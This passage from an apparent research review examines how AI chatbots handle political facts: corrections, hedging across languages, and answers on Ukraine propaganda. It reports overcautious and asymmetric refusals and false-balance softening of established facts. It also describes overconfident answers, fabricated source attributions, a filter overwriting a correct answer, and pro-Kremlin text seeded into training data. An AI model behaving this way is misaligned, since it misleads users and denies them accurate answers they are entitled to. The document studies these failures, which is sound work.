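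A week later, the chatbot's advantage had gone. When participants made judgments without help, those who had talked to the chatbot had lost about 0.10 points relative to the control group, while those who had seen links or a written explanation had not. The loss could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Jaidka and colleagues argue that the fading was the same in all three countries because they found no significant difference between them. But each country's sample had at most a 41% chance of detecting the main effects on fading, so the study could easily have missed real differences.

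The study did not measure whether participants thought the chatbot was biased. One man in India accepted that a photograph was misleading, but commented that the plight of poor Indian workers was still the same. This fits the evidence on human fact-checks, which change people's beliefs about a specific claim more than their wider views.

In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people in China believe a correction more when it comes from an AI. They showed 543 adults a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction labelled as coming from the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, the National Health Commission, or an unspecified online source. People believed the corrected statement more when it was attributed to the Commission than to either of the other sources, apparently because they found the Commission more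 credible. One would expect the opposite if people everywhere saw machines as more objective than officials. But most people would prefer a health authority on a medical matter like vaccination in pregnancy, and some respondents in China may hesitate to express doubt about a government body.

Xu and colleagues also tested two versions of the message. One gave only the evidence that the vaccine is safe, while the other began with common worries and then answered them. The second version worked better, and there was no sign that this depended on the source. Its approach avoids false balance because it raises objections only to refute them. Feroz and Kunst (2026) found something similar in an American study, *Can AI Debias the News?*, in which a language model rewrote opinion headlines from a liberal outlet. Replacing emotive words with milder ones had no effect on conservative readers' trust,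 but changing how the headline framed the issue increased it. The study used opinion headlines, so it is only weak evidence about factual claims, but it suggests that a polite tone will not win over suspicious readers if the answer ignores their concerns.

Health chatbots have had mixed results elsewhere in the region. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a research review, describes a trial of vaccine chatbots in several places. In the Thai group concerned with children's vaccination, fewer chatbot users lost confidence that vaccines work, but in Singapore's equivalent group, more lost confidence that vaccines are safe. Only 748 of the 2,045 participants remained in the analysis, so neither result is reliable.

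### How far the American results carry over

Comparable experiments on AI corrections of political facts seem to be missing or very rare in Africa, Latin America and continental Europe. The main American finding, that evidence from a chatbot can change beliefs even among people who distrust it, will probably hold elsewhere. Human fact-checks have worked in every country where researchers have tested them on a large scale, and no results from Britain, India or Singapore suggest that chatbots are different.

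The 28% figure is much less likely to hold in other countries. DiGiuseppe and Robison could warn Americans that ChatGPT favoured "the other party" because almost all of them have one. In the Netherlands or Brazil, a voter may dislike several parties to different degrees and not know which of them an American company would favour. People there may worry more that the chatbot serves a foreign government or business. That suspicion could be weaker than American partisanship because it has less to do with daily politics. It could also be stronger, and shared by the whole country, if the disputed fact concerns a border or a war.

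Testing this would need only small changes to the existing design. In India, for example, researchers could tell some participants that a chatbot's training data came mostly from American sources, tell others that it came mostly from Chinese sources, and give the rest no warning. Everyone would then discuss two false claims with the chatbot, one about trade and one about a territorial dispute. Researchers could add a group that has no conversation to measure how much of the change the chatbot caused, and interview participants again some weeks later to check whether suspicion makes corrections fade faster. DiGiuseppe and Robison measured beliefs only right after the conversation, so we don't know whether it does, even for Americans.

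People also compare the chatbot with different sources. An American who distrusts ChatGPT may distrust newspapers and government agencies just as much, and so have few sources they find more credible. Xu and colleagues' participants, by contrast, found a health authority more credible than the chatbot. Where people trust the statistical office or the public broadcaster, a chatbot might be more persuasive if it quoted that source prominently than if it presented a verdict as its own.

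The chatbot may also be less accurate in other countries. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study searched recent American news and could often find a fact-check of the headline they were judging. In a country with few fact-checkers and little reliable news online, the same model would find less evidence. If it was right about 90% of American headlines but only 60% of Bolivian ones, Bolivians would get a third of the benefit, even if they trusted it just as much.

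## How do readers take it when an AI hedges a factual claim?

A chatbot that finds little evidence about a Bolivian headline should say that it is unsure. This only helps if readers understand it roughly as intended, and people interpret such phrases quite differently. A *hedge*, such as "I think" or "it is possible that", marks a claim as uncertain, while a *strengthener*, such as "it is definitely", marks it as certain. *Calibration* is the match between how certain a source sounds and how often it is right. A well-calibrated chatbot is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure.

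### Uncertainty, softening and refusal

A cautious answer may report real uncertainty, soften a well-supported claim to avoid offending someone, or decline the question. Suppose a user asks whether unemployment has fallen since the recession in an invented country, where the rate peaked at 8.5% and is now 5.8%. Both figures come from a survey with a margin of error of 0.3 points.

Asked whether unemployment has fallen, a chatbot that reports the uncertainty might reply, "Yes, from about 8.5% to about 5.8%. Both are survey estimates, so the true fall is probably between 2.3 and 3.1 points." A softened reply might be, "Some would say that unemployment has fallen, although others see it differently." A refusal might be, "I can't discuss politics, but the statistical office publishes the figures." All three sound careful, but only the softened reply misrepresents the evidence, because a fall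 of 2.7 points is far too large for survey error to explain. The refusal doesn't answer the question, but it tells the user where to find the figures.

How much an AI should hedge depends on the figures. If the user asks about the whole period since the government took office, estimated unemployment went from 6.0% to 5.8%, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.4 points. The AI should then say that unemployment probably fell slightly but may not have. Based on the survey alone, the probability that it fell is about 82%, so the reply should still lean clearly towards "yes".

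A hedge can also describe the limits of the chatbot's own knowledge. "I think it was 5.8%" may only mean that the chatbot hasn't looked up a figure that nobody disputes, but a reader could easily conclude that the figure itself is in doubt. It is better for the chatbot to say what it is unsure of, for instance that it has not seen this month's release.

Refusals were common when chatbots were newer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots with 100 questions about the British general election in the two weeks before the vote in July 2024. ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. The Reuters Institute also describes a 2023 investigation in which two European non-profits, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, criticised Microsoft's Copilot for errors and "evasive answers" about Swiss and German elections.

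A chatbot that declines political questions is even-handed only if it declines both sides' questions equally often. *Clash of Languages* tested this by asking 11 models from early 2026 to argue for and against positions such as "environmental policies" and "gender policies" in 16 languages. The models refused only 790 of about 74,000 requests, but they refused to write the case against a position 2.86 times as often as the case for it, although three of the models accounted for most of the refusals. When they did write the case against, they hedged it more than the case for in every language, with an overall difference of 0.43 points on a five-point scale.

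An AI model graded the hedging, and the researchers did not check its grades against human ones. Some of the imbalance may also be justified, since the evidence against a climate policy could be weaker than the evidence for it. Still, the models hedged the opposing case more in all 16 languages, and someone who asks for only one side would not notice the difference.

### Do chatbots hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

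*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found only a weak link between hedging and error in models' answers, which suggests that hedges are a poor guide to real uncertainty. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three quarters of the errors came with no warning. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

These figures imply that about 44% of all the answers were wrong, so the questions were much harder than what most people ask. A reader would gain little by heeding the hedges, because someone who threw away every hedged answer and believed the rest would still be wrong 40% of the time.

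Vague questions produced a similar problem. Some prompts left out what they referred to, as "Has unemployment fallen?" leaves out the country and the period. The models attempted 471 answers to such prompts, and in only 27 they first stated an assumption or noted the missing context. A model that did neither for the unemployment question would be choosing a period without telling the user.

Developers may have trained the caution out of their models, because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer confident ones. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. In one study it describes, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. A user's anxiety doesn't change how certain the facts are, so in those cases the models were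 responding to tone.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 small to medium-sized open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probability a model internally assigned to its chosen answer matched its accuracy better than any phrase or percentage it wrote to express its confidence. The next best measure was how often the model gave the same answer when asked the same question ten times. Stated percentages did worst. Calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French, which suggests that a hedge is a less reliable signal to someone reading in Japanese or Italian than to someone reading in English.

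The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has been asking leading chatbots the same questions every day and scoring the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty, and civic responsibility includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which Full Fact published in October 2026, covers the first ten weeks, in which staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

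In Full Fact's benchmark, the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive ones. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that an earlier trial found dozens of major errors when chatbots assessed false claims. The benchmark results are better, though the two tests used different material. Some of the mistakes Full Fact had recorded before the benchmark were stated without hedging, such as Grok's identification of footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

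The October report refers to a "confidence problem" in its title, and most of the weaknesses it lists are missing caveats. Chatbots presented old policies and figures as current. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer. A model that gives a wrong answer one day and a right one the next should hedge on both days, because the variation is a sign of uncertainty in the model.

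Some claims need a stated scope rather than a hedge. "Patients pay for prescriptions" is true in England and false in Scotland, so adding "in England" makes the claim more exact without making it sound doubtful. Many political facts are like this, including unemployment figures, which need a stated period. Once a chatbot has stated a claim's scope, it may have little left to hedge.

### How people in different countries read the same phrase

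Even within one language, people attach different probabilities to a hedge. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked five people to rate from 0 to 100 how certain various sentences sounded. The table shows some of its examples, with the average of the five ratings for each.

| How the sentence puts it | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm…" | 25 | 45 | 35 |
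| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| "I would say…" | 55 | 70 | 62 |
| "The general consensus is that…" | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| A plain statement | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| "I'm positive that…" | 85 | 95 | 90 |

The ratings prove little, since they come from five people and one sentence of each kind, but two are relevant to political facts. The raters took "I cannot confirm" as a sign that the claim was probably false, though a chatbot may use it for a claim it hasn't checked. They also found the sentence about a general consensus slightly less certain than the plain statement, so a chatbot that attributes a well-established fact to "the consensus" to seem authoritative might make it sound less certain.

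Accountants have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers, because their rules depend on such words. An international standard may require a company to record a loss that is "probable". If German and American accountants take "probable" to mean different likelihoods, two identical companies will publish different accounts. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (Doupnik and Richter, 2003) compared American accountants with German-speaking ones, some of whom read the phrases in German and others in English. This design separated the effect of translation from that of the readers' own language and culture. The study also compared Germans with Austrians and Swiss, who share their language but not their nationality.

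The three main groups read the phrases significantly differently. Translation explained some of the differences, but language and culture explained more, so a perfect translation would not have removed the problem. In another study by Doupnik, German accountants read most of the phrases, including "probable", more conservatively than Americans did.

These were professionals applying technical standards, and members of the public might well disagree more. *A Study of Uncertainty Expressions in Australian Accounting and Auditing Standards* (Patel, Warnakulasuriya and Psaros, 2003) found that even within a single country, auditors varied considerably in how they read phrases such as "reasonable assurance". A chatbot that adjusted its hedges to the national average would therefore still mislead many people.

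Terranova and colleagues did similar work on AI answers. They had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, write correct answers with varying degrees of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Native speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability the AI seemed to assign to each answer. Across 80 answers in each language, the average range was 39% to 61% in English, 34% to 60% in Japanese and 47% to 69% in Italian. Japanese readers gave the most confident phrases lower values than any other group did, while Italian and Hindi readers gave the least confident phrases higher values than the others did. The groups differed least on moderately confident phrases.

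Terranova and colleagues had only seven to ten usable raters per language. The model also wrote separate phrases in each language, so Japanese readers may have seen milder phrases as well as reading them more mildly. Screening the raters may have hidden some variation too. The researchers dropped anyone who put the lower bound for a highly confident test phrase under 40%, or the upper bound for a very unconfident one over 60%. This removed three of the ten Hindi raters and none of the English ones. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have read the phrases in an unusual way, and the study set out to measure such differences.

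### Relying on hedged answers in four languages

People who notice a hedge don't necessarily act on it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models hedge and how people respond. They gave GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, all released in 2024, 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers, half hedged and half expressing certainty, so that the models would add such phrases themselves. Three raters per language classed GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

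GPT-4o's phrases for expressing certainty largely followed the habits that linguists have described in each language. In Japanese, 59% of these phrases were weak, whereas in English 96% were moderate or strong. Strong phrases made up 42% of the total in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These shares exclude the many answers in which the model left out such a phrase despite the prompt. It included one in 77% of its answers in Japanese, but in only 29% in English and 23% in Mandarin.

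The raters' own languages also affected the counts. English raters classed "it is likely" as moderate, but German raters classed "es ist wahrscheinlich", its nearest equivalent, as weak. French raters classed their phrase for "I think it is" as moderate, while Japanese raters classed the usual Japanese equivalent as weak. Some of the reported difference between languages therefore comes from how the three raters for each language interpreted the phrases.

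To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. They excluded Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it. Participants saw very hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, like "I think it's…". They chose either to use the AI's answer or to look it up later. Each person did 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The answer itself was hidden, so only the wording could influence the choice.

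People relied more on answers with these phrases, even the weak ones, in Japanese than in English. This may be because "I think" is a routine way to end a Japanese sentence, so readers don't take it as a warning. German speakers relied on strengtheners somewhat less in German than in English, and the French results were close to the English ones.

The researchers then combined reliance with accuracy. Their *overreliance risk* is the share of strengthened answers that people use, multiplied by the share of such answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o the results were:

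| Language | People relied on a strengthened answer | Strengthened answer was wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.7% |

In Japanese, for example, multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate gives 0.7891 × 0.1485 = 0.117. So out of 100 answers in which GPT-4o sounded certain, a Japanese speaker would accept about 12 wrong ones and an English speaker about seven, which makes the Japanese risk nearly 1.6 times the English one. Errors account for more of this gap than trust does. If people relied on Japanese answers only as much as on English ones, the Japanese risk would still be 9.9%. A developer could therefore remove more than half of the gap by making the model as accurate in Japanese as in English when it sounds certain, without changing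 its tone.

The measure also doesn't account for how often the model sounds certain. Since 59% of the Japanese phrases were weak, at most 41% were strong. If fewer than about 27% were strong, Japanese speakers would accept fewer strongly worded errors overall than English speakers, although they would probably accept more of the hedged ones.

There are other reasons not to treat 11.7% as a forecast. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, and multiplying them assumes that people are as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The English reliance rate averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the table does not compare the same people in two languages, though the researchers' separate analysis of Japanese speakers does. Bilinguals who volunteer for online studies may also read Japanese differently from people who speak only Japanese.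 Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4o and make fewer mistakes on such questions. The exam questions also left out American government, history and foreign policy, because the Japanese version of the test lacks those sections.

The Japanese results of the two AI studies can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese readers heard less confidence in strong phrases, while Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on them more. Someone may think that a chatbot sounds only fairly sure and still decide that this is good enough to accept its answer about the capital of Kiribati. A survey of how confident an answer sounds is therefore a poor guide to whether people will rely on it.

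Answers with no hedge or strengthener may matter most, because models seldom add either unless asked. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strengthened ones. Adding "I'm positive" makes an answer sound more certain, but it also reminds readers that there was room for doubt.

### Marked doubts and unchecked citations

A chatbot can also show its confidence visually. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) had 4,927 American adults read Google's AI search summaries from January 2024 for nine queries, including whether immigration takes or creates jobs, whether higher taxes on the wealthy raise revenue, and how governments fight inflation. The wording was the same for everyone, but some people saw parts of it highlighted. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or none.

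People trusted the AI's answer less when green highlighting marked its well-supported parts and orange marked its doubtful ones than when it had no highlighting. They trusted it even less when they saw only the orange. Li and Aral conclude that showing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design does not quite support this, because nobody saw only green. Green may have raised trust slightly while the orange beside it lowered trust by more. The safer conclusion is that marking the doubtful parts of an answer lowers trust in it, even if the well-supported parts are also marked.

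A loss of trust is not always bad, since people should trust doubtful claims less. But readers who saw the warning highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the results than readers of the plain answer. The highlighting seems to have made them lose interest in the answer, when ideally it would have led them to check it.

Citations had the opposite effect. People trusted the same text more when it linked to sources, and by about as much when one of the links was broken, irrelevant or invented. The researchers inserted a bad reference for seven of the nine queries, while Google's original answers to the other two already contained invented ones. The finding is limited because the experiment replaced only one reference per answer, not all of them, but evidently few people noticed. A developer who wants to look trustworthy therefore gains more from adding links than from admitting doubt,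 whether or not the links support the claim.

Hedges help readers when they fall on claims that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a non-political task. When hedges were placed on exactly the answers known to be wrong, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the AI chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on errors. Acceptance fell by 16 points for the errors it hedged and by 37 points for the correct answers it hedged.

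The two effects roughly cancel out. Out of 100 such hedges, 69 would fall on errors and stop people from accepting about 11 of them, while the other 31 would fall on correct answers and make people reject about 11 of those. The experiment was small, and the 16-point drop in acceptance of errors could be due to chance. But the result suggests that a model may not help readers overall even if most of its hedges fall on errors, and the hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* did so slightly less than 69% of the time.

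### Honesty, evasion or bias

When a chatbot hedges a political fact, a reader may think it is being honest, dodging the question, or protecting one side. No published study appears to have asked readers which they think or compared their answers by political views, and the closest evidence is about trust.

Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust in answers about inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but made no significant difference for gun control, immigration, police oversight or AI and jobs. One possible explanation is that Americans expect reliable facts about vaccine schedules and see a mark of doubt there as a defect, but already assume that claims about gun control are disputed. Consistent with this, participants trusted the gun control answers least in every format. However, nobody predicted this split between topics, and the explanation doesn't fit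 climate change, where highlighting lowered trust even though the topic is as divisive as immigration in the United States.

Li and Aral also asked people whether each answer was biased, but combined this with four other ratings, such as accuracy and completeness, into one trust score. On every query, the bias rating was the least closely related to the others, and the relationship was weakest for the query about inflation. So people who found an answer accurate did not reliably find it unbiased, and the fall in the combined score does not show that highlighting made answers look biased. Li and Aral could probably learn more from their existing data by analysing the bias rating alone.

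The hostile media effect suggests that partisans may read the same hedge differently. A government supporter who is certain that unemployment fell may find "it probably fell slightly" grudging or evasive, while an opponent may see it as a fair admission that the government's record is weak. If so, their reactions would reverse when the other party was in power. "Unverifiable" verdicts may do more harm, since they lowered trust even in true headlines in one of He and colleagues' studies.

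A pattern of hedges is better grounds for suspicion than a single hedge. If a conservative asks for arguments against several climate policies and gets more qualifications than a friend who asks for arguments in favour, that is evidence of a slant, or at least of a difference that needs explaining. How readers interpret a refusal probably also depends on their country, though this is untested. Where the state censors the press, people may well assume that a chatbot that won't discuss a border dispute is under government orders, while a Danish reader may attribute the same refusal to a cautious company.

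Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would write four replies to each of several factual questions: a plain answer, an honest hedge, a softened answer and a refusal. They would then ask supporters and opponents of the government whether each reply seemed careful, evasive or meant to protect someone. Most usefully, the test would show whether readers can tell the honest hedge from the softened answer. If they can't, hedging accurately does not improve a chatbot's reputation.

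### When ambivalence becomes false balance

On questions of value, an ambivalent answer is often the right one. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) instructed models to answer questions on a range of topics with a plain yes or no. They nearly always did, but on abortion and LGBT rights they tended to give a balanced reply. Balanced replies also looked more neutral to American readers when researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance.

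Hedging can mislead readers on factual questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, since nobody had shown otherwise, but added that it was fine for others to keep questioning it. This sounds open-minded, but it treats a matter of record as unsettled. According to research cited there, merely including a false position can sway an audience towards it, even when a fact-check accompanies it.

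Softening also helps one side more than the other. When a chatbot says that a well-supported claim is disputed, people who believe the claim lose little, but people who deny it get an excuse to keep denying it. Suppose that of 100 well-supported claims, 50 are unwelcome to one party and the other 50 to its rival. If the chatbot softens 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, it is applying different standards of evidence, even though every answer sounds polite. It could avoid this by softening all 100, but then its hedges would no longer distinguish strong claims from weak ones, and readers would learn to ignore them, as Japanese speakers seem to do with a routine "I think".

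Models don't always soften their claims when a user is sceptical. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed scepticism about science, and none moved towards false balance. One, a Llama model, nearly tripled its use of phrases asserting a scientific consensus. That is still poor calibration, because the evidence is the same whoever asks. A sceptic who gets a more emphatic answer than other people could reasonably feel lectured.

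Many political questions mix fact and value, so a single tone will not suit the whole answer. If a user asks whether the government has done a good job on unemployment, a chatbot could hedge the figures only as much as the survey's uncertainty requires, and be ambivalent only about whether the result was worth the trade-offs.

To find out whether a model is softening facts, a developer would have to test it directly on factual claims with equally strong evidence, half unwelcome to one political side and half to the other, and count how often it hedges each half. The two counts should be equal, but they should also be low, because the evidence is strong and a model that hedged every claim would have equal counts too.

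## Do the answers change with the language, the country and the model's origin?

A developer could make a model hedge equally for two American parties, but it could still answer the same question differently in Russian and English. Few users would notice, because most people ask in only one language.

A chatbot's answers can differ between languages without any of them being wrong. Suppose a bilingual country publishes two unemployment figures, and its French-language papers quote a survey-based rate while its English-language papers quote a count of benefit claimants. If the rate fell by 0.2 points while the count rose by 3,000, a chatbot that searches the local press may tell French speakers that unemployment fell and English speakers that it rose. Both answers would be accurate, and naming the measure would remove the conflict. Giving two groups contradictory accounts of who shelled a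 monastery is more serious, because at most one account can be true.

### How the differences arise

State control of the press can affect a model through its training text. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when the question was in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, but not when it was in Traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The developers were Western in both cases, so mainland censorship of the training text can explain the difference more easily than the developers' politics can.

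Solomon Messing, who co-wrote *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, has since tested how much of that text newer models have memorized. Messing gave them the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive Chinese phrases, 1,000 from state media talking points and 1,000 from ordinary web pages. The models completed the state media phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones, and much more often than the models in the original paper had. The newer models have therefore absorbed more of this material, though the test doesn't show whether they repeat it to users.

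Some pro-Russian text may have been placed in training data deliberately. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found content from Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Developers can filter such text out, as the Latvian company Tilde did for its own model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the company singled out Russian. Russian law on "LGBT propaganda", for example, in effect makes it a crime to depart publicly from the state's position, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly give one view.

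This is a good argument for filtering, because the balance of opinion in censored text is poor evidence. But factual neutrality requires applying the same rule to every language in which the law silences one side, and Tilde filtered only Russian this way. A reader who supports the Kremlin would probably call the filter proof of bias, even if it made the model more accurate.

Web search adds another source of differences. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters), gives an example from mid-2025. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use the broadcaster's own site where possible. Perplexity found nothing there about a salute, but replied that, according to the site, Musk had not given one. In a country with little coverage of an event,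 a model can misreport the lack of coverage as a denial.

Search can also carry facts from one language to another. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, by the American public broadcaster NPR, Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington describes how a chatbot found him the only refutation of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. The article also describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack and colleagues found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

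Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and some add a separate filter that checks the question or the answer. Noels and colleagues look for signs of each method. If a service returns an error message, or an identical refusal to many different questions, a filter is probably the cause. Refusals worded differently each time more likely come from the model's training. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a Chinese model can have a slant that its developers did not choose and could not legally remove.

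Finally, a model may adapt its answer to who appears to be asking, and the language of the question is one clue it could use. The best evidence for such adaptation comes from questions of opinion.

### The war in Ukraine in three languages

In January 2026 Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, published an EU-funded test of six chatbots: ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek and Alice, which belongs to the Russian technology company Yandex. Samokhodskyi asked each chatbot seven questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions were about well-known Russian claims, for example that Ukraine staged the killings of civilians in Bucha or hosted secret American bioweapons laboratories.

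*The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports that the four Western chatbots each answered 18 to 20 of 21 questions correctly (86% to 95%) and never endorsed propaganda outright. But each also gave one to four answers (5% to 19%) that presented established facts as a matter of perspective. A chatbot with four such answers still had at least 18 correct, so at least one answer must have counted as both correct and falsely balanced. This can happen because a reply can get every fact right and still suggest that the matter is open.

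Alice's answers depended almost entirely on the language. In Russian, it answered all seven questions and endorsed the Kremlin's account in six. In English, it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Russia's war in Ukraine*. Even with so few questions, chance can't plausibly explain such a contrast between Russian and English.

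Samokhodskyi also filmed Alice answering the English question about Bucha. It wrote a factually correct reply, then overwrote it with a refusal, which is unusually direct evidence of a filter. The recording doesn't show who ordered the filter. Samokhodskyi calls it deliberate censorship, which is the most natural explanation, but he writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the test does not aim to prove intent or infer causes.

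DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian contained no propaganda. In Russian, two of its seven answers used the Kremlin's terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion, and a third contained misleading facts. This evidence is weaker than the percentages (29% and 14%) suggest. If two propaganda answers were distributed at random among DeepSeek's 21 answers, both would be in Russian about one time in ten.

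Some of the examples of false balance are also debatable. When asked who provoked the conflict, Grok replied that this was "highly contentious and depends on one's perspective". Courts and UN investigators have established that Russia was the aggressor, so Samokhodskyi counts this reply as a failure. A reply that left Russia's aggression in doubt would be false balance. But the question of who provoked the conflict, unlike the question of who invaded, is also about causes and blame, and people who agree about every event can still disagree about those. A better answer would state plainly that Russia invaded and then explain what people dispute about the background.

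The chatbots people can use differ by country too. Nilsson-Julien notes that European sanctions and regulatory action have restricted access to Western models in Russia, and Samokhodskyi argues that Western companies' restrictions leave people in Belarus with Yandex and DeepSeek. Someone in Minsk could therefore get a worse answer than someone in Warsaw, even if each model answered the same way in every language.

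A larger test from Estonia suggests that a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it handles another country's propaganda. The Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models, without web search, 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian narratives, using neutral, biased and manipulative wording. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest in this 2026 benchmark, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 95.2. Qwen 3.6 Plus, from China's Alibaba, also did well, while models from France's Mistral were in the bottom third.

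An older Claude model, Opus 4.5, marked the answers. Disinformation experts at Propastop validated its marking, but a model may still give higher marks to answers written in its own family's style. The gap between Claude and its nearest rivals is therefore less certain than the gap between Qwen and Mistral.

The same model can also do well without search and badly with it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek V3.2 about the war in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, with 60 queries in each language. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, 18% of the answers cited Russian state-linked sources. An answer may cite a Russian outlet in order to report what Russia claims, but the figure shows that chatbots, including American ones, bring such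 sources to readers in Western Europe.

### False stories from China, Iran and Russia

NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested newer chatbots on newer stories. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put 30 English questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The questions were based on 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, one question was neutral ("did this happen?") and one assumed it was true ("why did this happen?").

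An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false story, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than searches did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful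 context.

One of Meta AI's answers shows what Google meant and why the objection is only partly right. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did the answer say that no official confirmation could be found. Readers who stopped before then would have seen a false story credited to a respectable magazine, with no warning.

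The chatbots' score of three quarters is below the 86% to 95% that Policy Genome found for Western models. The scoring rules differ, but the age of the stories probably matters too. Journalists and investigators have documented Bucha since 2022, whereas some of NPR's stories were only weeks old, so chatbots had fewer reliable sources to find. State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. If the shortage of reliable sources is the main difficulty, chatbots will be least reliable in the first days of an event, when people argue about it most.

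These tests all ask only about falsehoods that suit Russia, China or Iran, which is an important limitation for judging factual neutrality. A chatbot could do well by weighing the evidence or simply by disbelieving those three governments. To tell which, researchers would also have to test true statements by Moscow or Tehran and false ones by Kyiv or Washington. Without such a test, an Iranian reader could accept all of NPR's results and still think the chatbots are biased toward the United States.

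### Refusals and official narratives in Chinese and Russian models

Noels and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of refusals, using answers from 14 models, mostly from late 2024, to the request "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 answers and were most common from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, when the request was in Russian. Models from several countries withheld more about their own country's politicians than about foreign ones.

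That seems to conflict with the Policy Genome test, in which Yandex's assistant, Alice, refused nothing in Russian and nearly everything in English. The two were more than a year apart, and Yandex may have changed its approach. The questions also differed. The Russian state has a fixed account of Bucha that a chatbot can repeat, but it has no such account of each of 2,371 politicians, so refusing may be safer. If so, counting only refusals in the Policy Genome test would have made Alice look most open in Russian, the language in which it misled people most.

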